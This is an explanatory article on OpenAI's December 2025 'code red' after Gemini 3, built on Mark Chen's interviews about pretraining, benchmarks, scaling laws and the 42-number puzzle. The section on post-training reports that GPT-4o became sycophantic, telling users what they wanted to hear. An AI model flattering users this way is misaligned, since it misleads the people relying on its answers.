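# Mark Chen on Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

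## Gemini 3, the "code red" memo and the order of events

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release on 30 November 2022 set off the commercial boom in AI. OpenAI's largest rival, Google, uses the name Gemini for both its chatbot and the family of models behind it. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outscored ChatGPT on several standard tests. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Much of the press treated the memo as a sign that OpenAI's lead was slipping. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a calmer account in two interviews. He said that OpenAI already had unreleased models as good as Gemini 3 and that a code red was a way to focus the company.

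### Chen's job

Chen has worked at OpenAI since 2018, according to a biography by the chip designer Arm. He recalls that the company had about 20 people then. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that it had 3,200 by December 2025, about 500 of them in research. Chen runs the research group with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen described how the two of them set priorities. Every one to two months they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They then divide OpenAI's computing power among the projects, and researchers can see what the company cares about more clearly from that division than from any speech. Chen said the hardest decision is to tell a team that OpenAI cannot fund its project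 for now. By his account, exploratory research takes more computing power than training the models OpenAI releases.

Chen's job affects how much weight the comments on Gemini 3 deserve. Chen sees test results for models that nobody outside OpenAI has tried, but is also responsible for the research programme that critics said had fallen behind, and so is not a neutral source.

### How companies train these models

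Much of the dispute concerns pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next word. To predict well, it has to absorb many facts. After enough accounts of the Moon landings, for instance, it will complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon with Neil Armstrong's name. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. A company can build several products on one base model, so a gain or a flaw in pretraining carries over to all of them.

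Post-training covers the later phases of training, which shape how the model behaves and what it does well. For example, to train GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and used their choices. According to a Wall Street Journal feature reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way scored barely higher on OpenAI's internal evaluations of science and reasoning, yet people liked their answers far more. The same method helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear.

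Reasoning models are also produced in post-training. Developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering, so on a competition math problem a model can try one approach, find the error and start again. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Pachocki pushed hard for more. These models answer hard questions better, but they need more time and computing power, and the extra work is mostly wasted on tasks like drafting an email.

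By late 2025, many people in the industry believed that pretraining would bring few further gains. Google, however, credited Gemini 3's improvements to both pretraining and post-training, which Kahn and colleagues say surprised many insiders. If Google was right, OpenAI had a rival that was still improving its models through pretraining, which others had largely dismissed.

### Gemini 3's scores and Gemini's users

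Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025), in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, gave these results for Gemini 3 Pro, the first model in the series:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers | 1501 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from experts in many fields, without tools | 37.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.9% |
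| MathArena Apex | The hardest problems from recent mathematics contests | 23.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that combine images and text | 81% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 72.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line | 54.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 76.2% |

These are Google's own figures. Google claimed first place or a record on LMArena and MathArena Apex, but on SWE-bench Verified it claimed only a large improvement over its previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and said it beat Gemini 3 on several tests of coding and computer use, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

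LMArena, the ranking Altman would soon name as a target, scores models on the Elo scale used in chess, where only the difference between two ratings has meaning. If one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of the votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The votes measure which answer people prefer, and GPT-4o had already climbed the ranking without becoming much better at science. Google had also held first place before, for more than six months with Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Hassabis and colleagues noted.

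Google could also release the model to a great many people at once. On launch day, it made Gemini 3 available in its search engine, in the Gemini app and to developers. It had not added any earlier Gemini model to search at launch.

The Gemini app was already growing quickly before Gemini 3 came out. Its monthly users rose 44%, from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October, according to Google figures in Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. The growth followed the August release of Nano Banana, an image generator that became very popular. Gemini 3 could not have caused it, since Google (2025) had already announced the 650 million figure with its third-quarter results.

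OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Its monthly total must have been at least that high and was probably a good deal higher, because it would also include people who used ChatGPT only once a month. Comparing the 800 million with Gemini's 650 million monthly users therefore makes the race look closer than it was.

Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, published estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 810 million monthly users in November and Gemini had 346 million. Both numbers look low, since Gemini's is little more than half of Google's own figure and ChatGPT's barely exceeds OpenAI's weekly count. The growth rates are probably more useful, because the same method produced both. From August to November, Gemini grew by roughly 30% and ChatGPT by about 5%. Gemini kept growing, and Google reported 950 million monthly users for the app in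 its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

### Altman's two messages

Altman had warned staff about Google before the code red, in a memo that became known for its remark about "rough" vibes. Reports differ on when he sent it. Palazzolo (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Warns of ‘Headwinds’ From Resurgent Google*, reported the memo in The Information on 20 November and dated it to "last month", meaning October. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, wrote on 2 December that Altman had sent it the week before. That cannot be right, because reporters from The Information were discussing the memo on the publication's show on 21 November. The Daily Upside placed it in November, at the time of Gemini 3's launch. October has the best support, because Palazzolo had the story first and described the memo as foreshadowing the launch.

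The date shows that Altman knew Google's model was coming. OpenAI's researchers had heard that Google had a new model that seemed to have surpassed theirs in how it was developed. Altman told staff that Google's progress could bring "temporary economic headwinds" and that OpenAI had work to do but was catching up fast. The Decoder adds that he praised Google's recent work, especially in pretraining, and told staff about a new OpenAI model, code-named Shallotpeat. A person familiar with that model said it was meant to fix faults in OpenAI's pretraining. Still, Altman wanted most of the research team to stay focused on the long-term goal of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and accepted that OpenAI might fall "temporarily behind in the current regime". He was blunter in August 2026, when, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), he told TIME that in pretraining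 "we fell behind where we wanted to be."

In his memo of 1 December, Altman turned to short-term improvements to ChatGPT. According to the Journal's account, as relayed by Fox Business, he wanted it to be faster, more reliable and more personalised, and to answer a wider range of questions. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), which draws on The Information's report, adds image generation to the list.

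According to the Journal's later feature, as reposted by Low, Altman's first priority was "better use of user signals", and he gave the top of LMArena as an example of where OpenAI should be. User signals are the clicks and choices that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. The Journal reported that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now have the benefits.

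To make room, Altman delayed several projects:

- advertising in ChatGPT
- AI agents for health and for shopping
- Pulse, a personal assistant
- Sora, the company's video generator, which he wanted to pause for eight weeks

Kahn and colleagues point out that OpenAI had been counting on revenue from several of the delayed projects, especially advertising. The people responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold a daily call. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited its own sources, who said Altman had called for a "surge" and was redirecting resources within the company to speed up the work.

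Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Nobody outside the company could check this claim at the time. SiliconANGLE noted that the Journal's sources did not specify which tasks the model was better at. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, which fits the promised timing.

OpenAI grades urgent problems yellow, orange or red, and *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) confirms that red is the highest level. The company had already declared two code oranges in 2025. The first, in the spring, dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy. During the second, in October, executives pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth, so the December code red escalated an effort already under way. OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January 2026, after a second round of releases.

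Grant and Metz (2022), in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, reported on 21 December 2022 that Google's management had declared its own "code red" in response to ChatGPT, and compared the declaration to pulling a fire alarm. Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, reported that a Google executive called the response to such chatbots make or break for the company. Three years later the two companies' positions had reversed, and reporters emphasized the symmetry.

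### Which of Chen's interviews answered the memo

Chen's podcast interview came out on 1 December, the same day as Altman's memo, but it was recorded more than a week earlier, so it was not a rebuttal. Core Memory's *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025) states that the conversation took place "just a couple of days" after Google released Gemini 3, and the interviewer says "a few days" in the recording. Chen's claim about matching models was a reply to Gemini 3 itself. He made it after Altman's October warning, so OpenAI's leaders had already had some weeks to consider Google's progress.

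According to Drew's *Anthropic's CEO Says He Doesn't Do 'Code Reds'*, The Information reported the code red on the day of the memo. Chen responded directly later, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, published on 18 December 2025. By then GPT-5.2, the first result of the alert, had been out for a week.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Goldman |
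| By 21 December 2022 | Google's management declares a code red | Grant and Metz |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI declares a code orange over sycophancy | Low |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5; Google releases Nano Banana | Low |
| October 2025 | Altman warns staff of "rough" vibes | Palazzolo |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares a code orange over ChatGPT's growth | Low |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | Hassabis and colleagues |
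| A few days later | Chen records the podcast interview | Core Memory |
| 20 November 2025 | The Information reveals the October memo | Palazzolo |
| Late November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | SiliconANGLE |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman declares the code red | Bloomberg |
| 1 December 2025 | Chen's podcast interview comes out | Core Memory |
| 3 December 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company has no need of code reds | Drew |
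| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | Kahn and colleagues |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI releases a new image generator | Kahn and colleagues |
| 18 December 2025 | Bloomberg publishes its interview with Chen | Bloomberg |
| Late January 2026 | Planned end of the code red | Kahn and colleagues |
| August 2026 | eWeek reports Altman's admission to TIME about pretraining | eWeek |

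## Chen's case: matching models, rebuilt pretraining and a routine alert

### Models "at the level of Gemini 3"

On Core Memory's podcast, its host, the journalist Ashlee Vance, asked Chen how OpenAI's researchers react when a rival releases a model. Chen called Gemini 3 "a pretty good model" and said OpenAI had internal models "that perform at the level of Gemini 3". He was "pretty confident" that the company would release them soon and could follow them with better ones.

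Chen's claim was fairly modest. He said only that OpenAI had matched Gemini 3, whereas Altman wrote in a memo soon afterwards that an OpenAI model was ahead. Chen did not name a model or a test, and he based the comparison on benchmarks, which he said "only tell you so much". But he also promised an early release, so outsiders would soon be able to check the claim.

The timing of GPT-5.2 supports Chen's claim that OpenAI already had a new model on the way, though it doesn't show how good the model was. OpenAI released it ten days after the memo, and developing a large model takes months, so most of the work must have come before the code red. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped with the release but were "not the reason it's coming out this week in particular", according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on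 ChatGPT*.

Chen also described what OpenAI's existing models could do. A few days after the launch of GPT-5 Pro, the version of GPT-5 for the hardest questions, he met a physicist who had found such models "cute but not super useful". At Chen's urging, the physicist gave GPT-5 Pro his latest paper. The model worked for 30 minutes and, in Chen's words, "just got it". Chen, who helps coach the US team for the international programming olympiad, had also watched OpenAI's models overtake him at contest problems, and then Pachocki a month or two later. These stories are evidence of rapid progress at OpenAI, but neither includes a comparison with Gemini 3.

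### The 42 puzzle

Chen likes to test new models on a mathematics puzzle. He hesitated before describing it on the podcast, because a model might then see it in training. The task is to build a random number generator that returns each whole number from 0 to 41 with equal probability, using only generators modulo the primes below 42. A generator modulo 7, for example, returns each number from 0 to 6 with equal probability. The solver has to make as few calls to these generators as possible on average. Chen said that models came close to the best solution but that he had not yet seen one find it.

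He did not give the answer, so the solution here is not his. An easy method uses the factorization 42 = 2 × 3 × 7. Three calls, one each to the generators modulo 2, 3 and 7, give 42 equally likely combinations, one for each number.

Two calls to the generator modulo 41 do better, giving 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely pairs. Since 1,680 = 42 × 40, the solver can assign 40 pairs to each of the 42 numbers and start again if the leftover pair comes up. This takes an average of 2 × 1,681/1,680, or about 2.001 calls. Chen may have had this kind of near miss in mind, although he did not say what the models had tried.

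To get rid of the leftover pair, the solver has to let the first result decide which generator to call second. No fixed pair of generators will work without restarts, because the number of combinations is then a product of two primes, and 42 has three different prime factors. The first call is to the generator modulo 41, and its result, *r*, determines the rest:

| First result *r* | Number of results | Second call | Number returned |
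|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 21 | modulo 2, giving *s* | 2*r* + *s* |
| 21 to 34 | 14 | modulo 3, giving *s* | 3(*r* − 21) + *s* |
| 35 to 40 | 6 | modulo 7, giving *s* | 7(*r* − 35) + *s* |

Each row produces every number from 0 to 41 exactly once. The probability of any given number is therefore

(1/41)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7) = (1/41)(41/42) = 1/42.

This method always takes exactly two calls, and no method can do better. Each result of the first call has a probability of at least 1/41, so if a method ever stopped there, it would return that number with a probability of at least 1/41, which is more than 1/42.

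Chen's complaint covered every model he had tried, so the puzzle does not favour OpenAI over Google, but it does show why he wanted more than benchmark scores. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, an interview Latent Space published on 25 June 2026, he described "benchmaxing", in which a developer collects problems very similar to those in a benchmark and overtrains a model on them, so its score rises by more than its general ability. He also said that the field was in an "evals crisis", because there were few trusted tests and models had already mastered the familiar ones.

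Chen described some of OpenAI's precautions in the same interview. One team writes the tests and another improves the models, which gives the test writers a reason to make the tests hard. Outside organisations have built some of the harder mathematics and science tests. If OpenAI followed these practices in 2025, its internal results deserve more trust than company marketing usually does. But Chen's doubts about benchmarks apply to OpenAI's scores as much as to Google's.

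### Lost "muscle" and the return to pretraining

Chen was more candid about how OpenAI came to need new models. He told Vance that the company had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when pretraining and post-training seemed to be working well and few people saw a need for anything else. He told Latent Space that OpenAI's own staff had asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, among others, with the conviction to continue.

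The bet produced o1 and the reasoning models that followed, but other work suffered. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws* quotes Chen admitting on the podcast that the company "lost a little bit of muscle" in pretraining and post-training during two years of work on reasoning. He said that he and Pachocki had spent the past half-year "supercharging" pretraining, which puts the start of that effort around May 2025, well before Gemini 3. They had built a new team for it, and Chen thought OpenAI could "go head-to-head with Gemini 3 easily on pre-training".

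If this account is right, OpenAI's weakness came from a choice about where to put its people and computing power, which the company could reverse. Other evidence fits this account. According to Analytics India Magazine, the research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose claims about OpenAI's pretraining gave critics much of their material, later wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI "has now fixed their pretraining problems".

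Chen's explanation also concedes part of the critics' case, because needing to rebuild pretraining implies that OpenAI had lost some of its strength there. The Information had reported that OpenAI was struggling with pretraining, and said this mattered because many researchers think better pretraining is the key to making models generalise, or handle subjects outside their training data. OpenAI's early bet on reasoning no longer set it apart either. Chen himself said that everyone in the field now regarded reasoning as "a primitive you can't live without".

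Analytics India Magazine quotes Chen as saying that OpenAI did not think scaling was dead "at all", saw "a lot of room" in pretraining, and had already begun to train "much stronger models".

Behind this view are scaling laws, the regular patterns that researchers find when they train models of different sizes. As a developer uses more computing power, with a larger model and more data, the model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. In a simple version, the part of the error that more training can remove is

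*L* = *aC*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in *C* cuts *L* by the same proportion. If *b* were 0.05, for instance, the cut would be about 11% each time.

Chen told Latent Space in June 2026 that scaling laws had held for "almost 10 orders of magnitude", nearly a ten-billion-fold range, and that he saw no reason for them to stop. He said that people had announced the end of pretraining many times, always pointing to some bottleneck, and that better engineering or a new research idea had got past it each time.

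That record is a good reason to doubt that pretraining had hit a wall in 2025, but it does not show that the next improvement will be worth the money. Under the formula above, each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much computing power as the last, so the law could still hold long after the gains had become too expensive to pursue. Chen's case is stronger if OpenAI also found ways to get more from the same computing power, and his reported remarks to colleagues describe such an advance.

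### What Chen reportedly told colleagues about Garlic

In the last week of November 2025, Chen told some colleagues about a new model code-named Garlic. The Information's second-hand account of this came from one person with knowledge of the remarks. By that account, Garlic was doing well against Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenAI's internal evaluations of coding and reasoning, and Chen said the company wanted to release a version as soon as possible. The reporter inferred that it might appear as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 by early 2026. Some later accounts mixed this guess with Chen's own remarks.

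*OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* (Sun, 2025) summarizes the same report more fully. Chen said OpenAI had solved key problems in pretraining and improved on GPT-4.5, which it had released in February 2025. Garlic also included fixes from the work on Shallotpeat. As a result, OpenAI could give a smaller model knowledge that had previously required a much larger one. Chen added that the company was already using what it had learned from Garlic to develop a bigger model.

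A smaller model saves money mainly because it costs less to run. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, a computer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model produces. A model with one trillion parameters would need about two trillion operations per token, and one with 250 billion would need a quarter of that. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts toward the total. A smaller model also needs less memory, so it can run on fewer chips.

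OpenAI would make these savings on every answer it gives its hundreds of millions of users. They would be especially valuable for reasoning models, which may produce thousands of tokens before they reply. Training would also take less compute. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model a quarter of the size needs about a quarter of the compute to train on the same data. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems and the training rewards the successful ones. If each attempt takes less compute, OpenAI can run more of them.

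Garlic was not yet ready for release. Sun notes that it still needed post-training, testing and safety evaluations, and that good internal results do not always carry over to practical work. Chen also had a reason to encourage his audience. On the podcast he compared managing researchers to coaching young contestants and said that much of it was "morale management". But his audience worked at OpenAI, and some of them could probably have looked up Garlic's results, so exaggerating would have been risky.

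### Why Chen would not chase rivals, and why OpenAI declares code reds

Vance also asked how OpenAI could keep to its own plans while rivals overtook it on benchmarks. Chen replied that a lab can always release "an incremental update" that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but that this is not a sustainable way to do research. He said OpenAI was "not in the business of replicating the results of other labs". He thought it far more valuable to find the next major method, as OpenAI had with reasoning, because the lab that finds it first comes to understand the related research problems and can shape how the method develops.

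Vance pointed out that mature technology companies tend to cut research in favour of whatever makes money. Chen called this a trap. He said OpenAI was still "a pure AI research company" at its core, and that the commercial value would come easily if its research was the best.

In his December interview with Bloomberg, Chen described the code red as a familiar management tool for "focusing effort on one particular topic". OpenAI's leaders had declared code reds before, he said, each time telling employees to drop less important tasks and work on a single goal.

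Other executives gave much the same explanation. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reported what the chief operating officer said at a conference on 9 December. Lightcap said that many businesses call code reds from time to time and described this one as "a way of forcing company focus". For a company "doing a bazillion things", he found it "actually quite refreshing". Simo said that the alert helped staff see which work they could put off.

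According to Windows Central, Altman said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared. This supports Chen's calm tone. But Altman also said that the right response to "a competitive threat" was to focus on it and deal with it quickly. The alert could have been standard procedure and still a response to a real emergency.

Earlier alerts only partly support Chen's claim that the code red was routine. He spoke of previous code reds, but the earlier 2025 alerts that reporters described were only code oranges. OpenAI clearly made a habit of declaring alerts, but December's was more serious than the others known from that year.

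Such alerts also become less effective if a company uses them too often. About three months later, according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*, Simo told staff that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but doubted that it made sense to keep "declaring codes for everything". The urgency had by then outlasted the alert's planned end in January, which does not fit well with Lightcap's description of a short burst of focus that the company would soon "come out of".

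### Whether the two positions fit together

Chen told a podcast audience that a lab should not react to its rivals, but he was helping to run a company that had just reorganised its work because of one. The most charitable reading is that his advice and the reorganisation concerned different parts of OpenAI. Chen was talking about research, where projects take years. Much of the work that Altman's memo called for was on the product, and OpenAI could do it without changing its long-term research goals.

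Chen's later comments support this reading. He told Latent Space that the high-level research roadmap should stay stable, while the order of the work and the resources for each part could change. According to Dataconomy, he told the Financial Times in early 2026 that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research, and that putting models into real-world use helped the science by speeding up feedback. He also told staff that the year's roadmap included work towards "an automated scientist", which goes beyond an incremental update to ChatGPT.

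Still, research and products share a limited supply of computing power. Chen himself had said that how OpenAI divides it shows what the company really values. Dataconomy reports that the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E had limited resources and that OpenAI had wound down several projects outside language models. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a former senior employee says that people could in theory pursue other research but found it very hard to get resources, and so felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Jerry Tworek, who had led the reasoning work that Chen held up as the model of a bold bet, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years.

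These accounts come from people who had left, and some staff will be disappointed whenever a company sets priorities. But Chen's own description of the research programme changed too. In November 2025 he spoke of ranking about 300 projects. By June 2026 he told Latent Space that OpenAI was "really focusing our bets". Three to five bets from each research group were tied to the main roadmap, he said, and leaders gave more direction on computing power, though managers kept some to use as they liked. He still thought new ideas mattered, but expected room for only a few large ones before AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

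Chen did not contradict himself on the goals of OpenAI's research, because a narrower programme can still be a long-term one. The idea that competition did not affect that research is less convincing. Altman wanted ChatGPT at the top of LMArena and promised a model that would beat Gemini 3, and both aims are part of the race for short-lived leads that Chen had advised researchers to avoid.

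## The case that OpenAI had fallen behind, and how the press told it

The critics' stronger argument was that OpenAI had a problem in pretraining, which a company may need months to fix. Gemini 3's high scores were weaker evidence, since a lab can lose first place on a benchmark and win it back a month later.

### Why pretraining worried people

Soon after the launch, The Information argued that Altman had reason to worry about how Google had made Gemini 3 so good. Google's gains came from pretraining, the phase that many researchers consider the key to generalising. Developers choose post-training data for particular fields, such as medicine or law, while pretraining covers far more subjects, and the model learns connections between them that nobody chose to teach it. Those connections should matter most on problems with no close match in the training data, such as finding a cure for a disease.

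Reports about OpenAI's work fit this argument. The Decoder reported that some optimisations stopped working as the model got larger during GPT-5's development. Developers test ideas on small models because it is cheap, then use the successful ones in a large run. If an improvement disappears at the larger size, the company may find out only after spending much of the money. Kahn and colleagues also reported what they called rumours that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones.

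The Decoder's account also reverses Chen's order of events. Chen admitted that OpenAI had lost "muscle" in pretraining and said its work on reasoning was the cause, whereas The Decoder wrote that trouble with pretraining had pushed OpenAI towards reasoning. The order matters because renewed attention can fix neglect, but it might not be enough if OpenAI had tried hard at pretraining and failed. Chen dated the reasoning bet to more than two years before the interview, so it can't have begun as a response to problems with GPT-5, though those problems could have led OpenAI to put more into reasoning later.

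### SemiAnalysis's claim about GPT-4o

In *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis on 28 November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last "new frontier model" for which OpenAI's top researchers had "completed a successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed". A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

A quick reader might conclude that OpenAI had gone 18 months without finishing a pretraining run. That would be false, because it released GPT-4.5, a very large new base model, in February 2025. The claim holds only because of its qualifiers:

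| Qualifier | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "completed" | Runs still under way in November 2025 |
| "successful" | GPT-4.5, if its results count as a failure |
| "full-scale" | Smaller base models, however good |
| "broadly deployed" | Unreleased models, and arguably GPT-4.5 |
| "new frontier model" | New base models that were not among the best of their time |

GPT-4.5 is a borderline case. Many people found it disappointing, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is "successful". OpenAI also released it only as a research preview, at first to subscribers paying $200 a month, and ended developers' access that July.

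GPT-5 is harder to exclude, because it was a frontier model that OpenAI gave to all ChatGPT users in August 2025. The claim can be true only if GPT-5 used an older base model or if its pretraining was less than "full-scale", a term with no standard definition.

Chen and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because Chen was talking about models OpenAI had not yet released, while SemiAnalysis counted only models in wide use.

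The remark about OpenAI was also an aside in a long article about TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's record as a contrast, to show that TPUs had passed the hardest test in AI hardware, but they cited no source for that record. The contrast also doesn't show that chips explain the difference. They write that OpenAI had not yet deployed any TPUs, so it must have trained GPT-4o, which SemiAnalysis counts as OpenAI's last success, without them.

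### GPT-5's smaller training run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports the idea that GPT-5's pretraining was fairly small. GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model whose final training run took less computing power than its predecessor's. Epoch AI attributed the drop mainly to cost.

Its example is a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the techniques behind reasoning models, spending another $4 million to triple the post-training budget helps at least as much as spending another $400 million to triple the pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the total cost in the example from $202 million to $22 million.

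OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. But a larger model is slower and more expensive to post-train, and post-training takes many experiments and a lot of good data. Epoch AI thought competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, had left OpenAI too little time for this.

The smaller final run does not mean that OpenAI was doing less research. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more computing power once experiments are included.

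Epoch AI also thought GPT-4.5 had probably been an attempt at GPT-5. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

Transformer's own explanation puts more weight on a shortage of chips. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 of the necessary chips, called GPUs, at the start of 2025, and such a run would take at least 200,000 of them. Tying up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Bob McGrew, a former chief research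 officer at OpenAI, likewise wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was on hold until the easier gains from reasoning were used up.

A shortage of chips explains why OpenAI did not build a model a hundred times larger, but not why optimisations failed as GPT-5 grew, or why Google found gains in pretraining while OpenAI struggled to. OpenAI probably had both good reasons to favour post-training and technical trouble with pretraining.

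### What former insiders said

Jerry Tworek, the former head of OpenAI's reasoning work, gave the bluntest criticism under his own name. When he returned to the subject on Vance's podcast in January 2026, soon after leaving OpenAI, he said of Google's comeback, "I think it's OpenAI's fumble," according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's recently departed VP of research calls Google's comeback 'OpenAI's fumble'* (2026). He said a company with OpenAI's advantages "should always stay ahead".

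Tworek also credited Google with doing "a lot of things right", and described its models as "very, very close now in capability". He was describing a lost lead, but he did not say that Google was ahead. He would not say what OpenAI's mistakes were. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said that the company had moved too slowly and suggested that staff departures can be symptoms of deeper problems. None of this confirms the reports about pretraining.

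His reason for leaving doesn't explain Google's progress either. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) says he found it hard to keep doing high-risk work as OpenAI grew more conservative. But he thought the other large AI companies, which include Google, had become conservative too.

Departures were part of the wider case against OpenAI. Goldman reported that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had gone to Meta and to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Chen had objected to this picture on Core Memory's podcast, saying that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them had turned it down. Both accounts can be true, since Chen's direct reports were a small part of a research staff of about 500.

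A former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and colleagues was more worried about the business. If Google overtook OpenAI in "raw performance", the researcher said, it would "kill" OpenAI's sales to developers, and Google might also give Gemini away and undercut ChatGPT subscriptions. This prediction was not evidence that Google had already overtaken OpenAI.

### Role reversal, panic and money

Many reporters built their stories around the parallel with Google's own code red in 2022. "Now the roles have reversed once again," Goldman wrote. The parallel shows how much Google had improved, but OpenAI's position in 2025 was quite different from Google's in 2022. Google then had no public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that its own chatbot had not reached a level where the company could release it. In 2025 OpenAI still had the most popular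 chatbot in the world, and the dispute was over whether it had the best model.

Other coverage treated the memo as an emergency. eWeek ran the headline *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* (2025), and The Daily Upside described OpenAI as "under siege". But an employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that staff had been getting distracted and welcomed the focus. Kahn and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had called earlier code reds over threats ranging from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Anthropic's Claude. This supports Chen's statement that the company had used them before, although it also shows that they were responses to rivals.

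OpenAI also had reasons to improve ChatGPT that were unrelated to Google. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) called Gemini "the real threat", but also described GPT-5's bumpy launch, after which some users complained of a "lobotomization of GPT-4o".

Abram Brown, the weekend editor at The Information, which broke the story, responded to the code red with "What theatrics!" He thought OpenAI had lost its lead and that Gemini 3 made ChatGPT seem "quite dated". But his advice was close to Chen's in that he wanted Altman to stop trying to outdo each new model from a rival. Brown wanted OpenAI to concentrate on a few useful applications, while Chen wanted it to look for the next major research advance.

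Financial reporters explained why even a small loss of ground could hurt OpenAI. Goldman wrote that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion. Wrede (2025), in *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top*, cited an HSBC forecast that OpenAI could have $213 billion in revenue by 2030 and still lose more than $70 billion. Google could fund its models from its other businesses, and its parent company had more than $100 billion in quarterly revenue. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, told Wrede there was "a very high probability" that Google would have the leading model at least into 2026.

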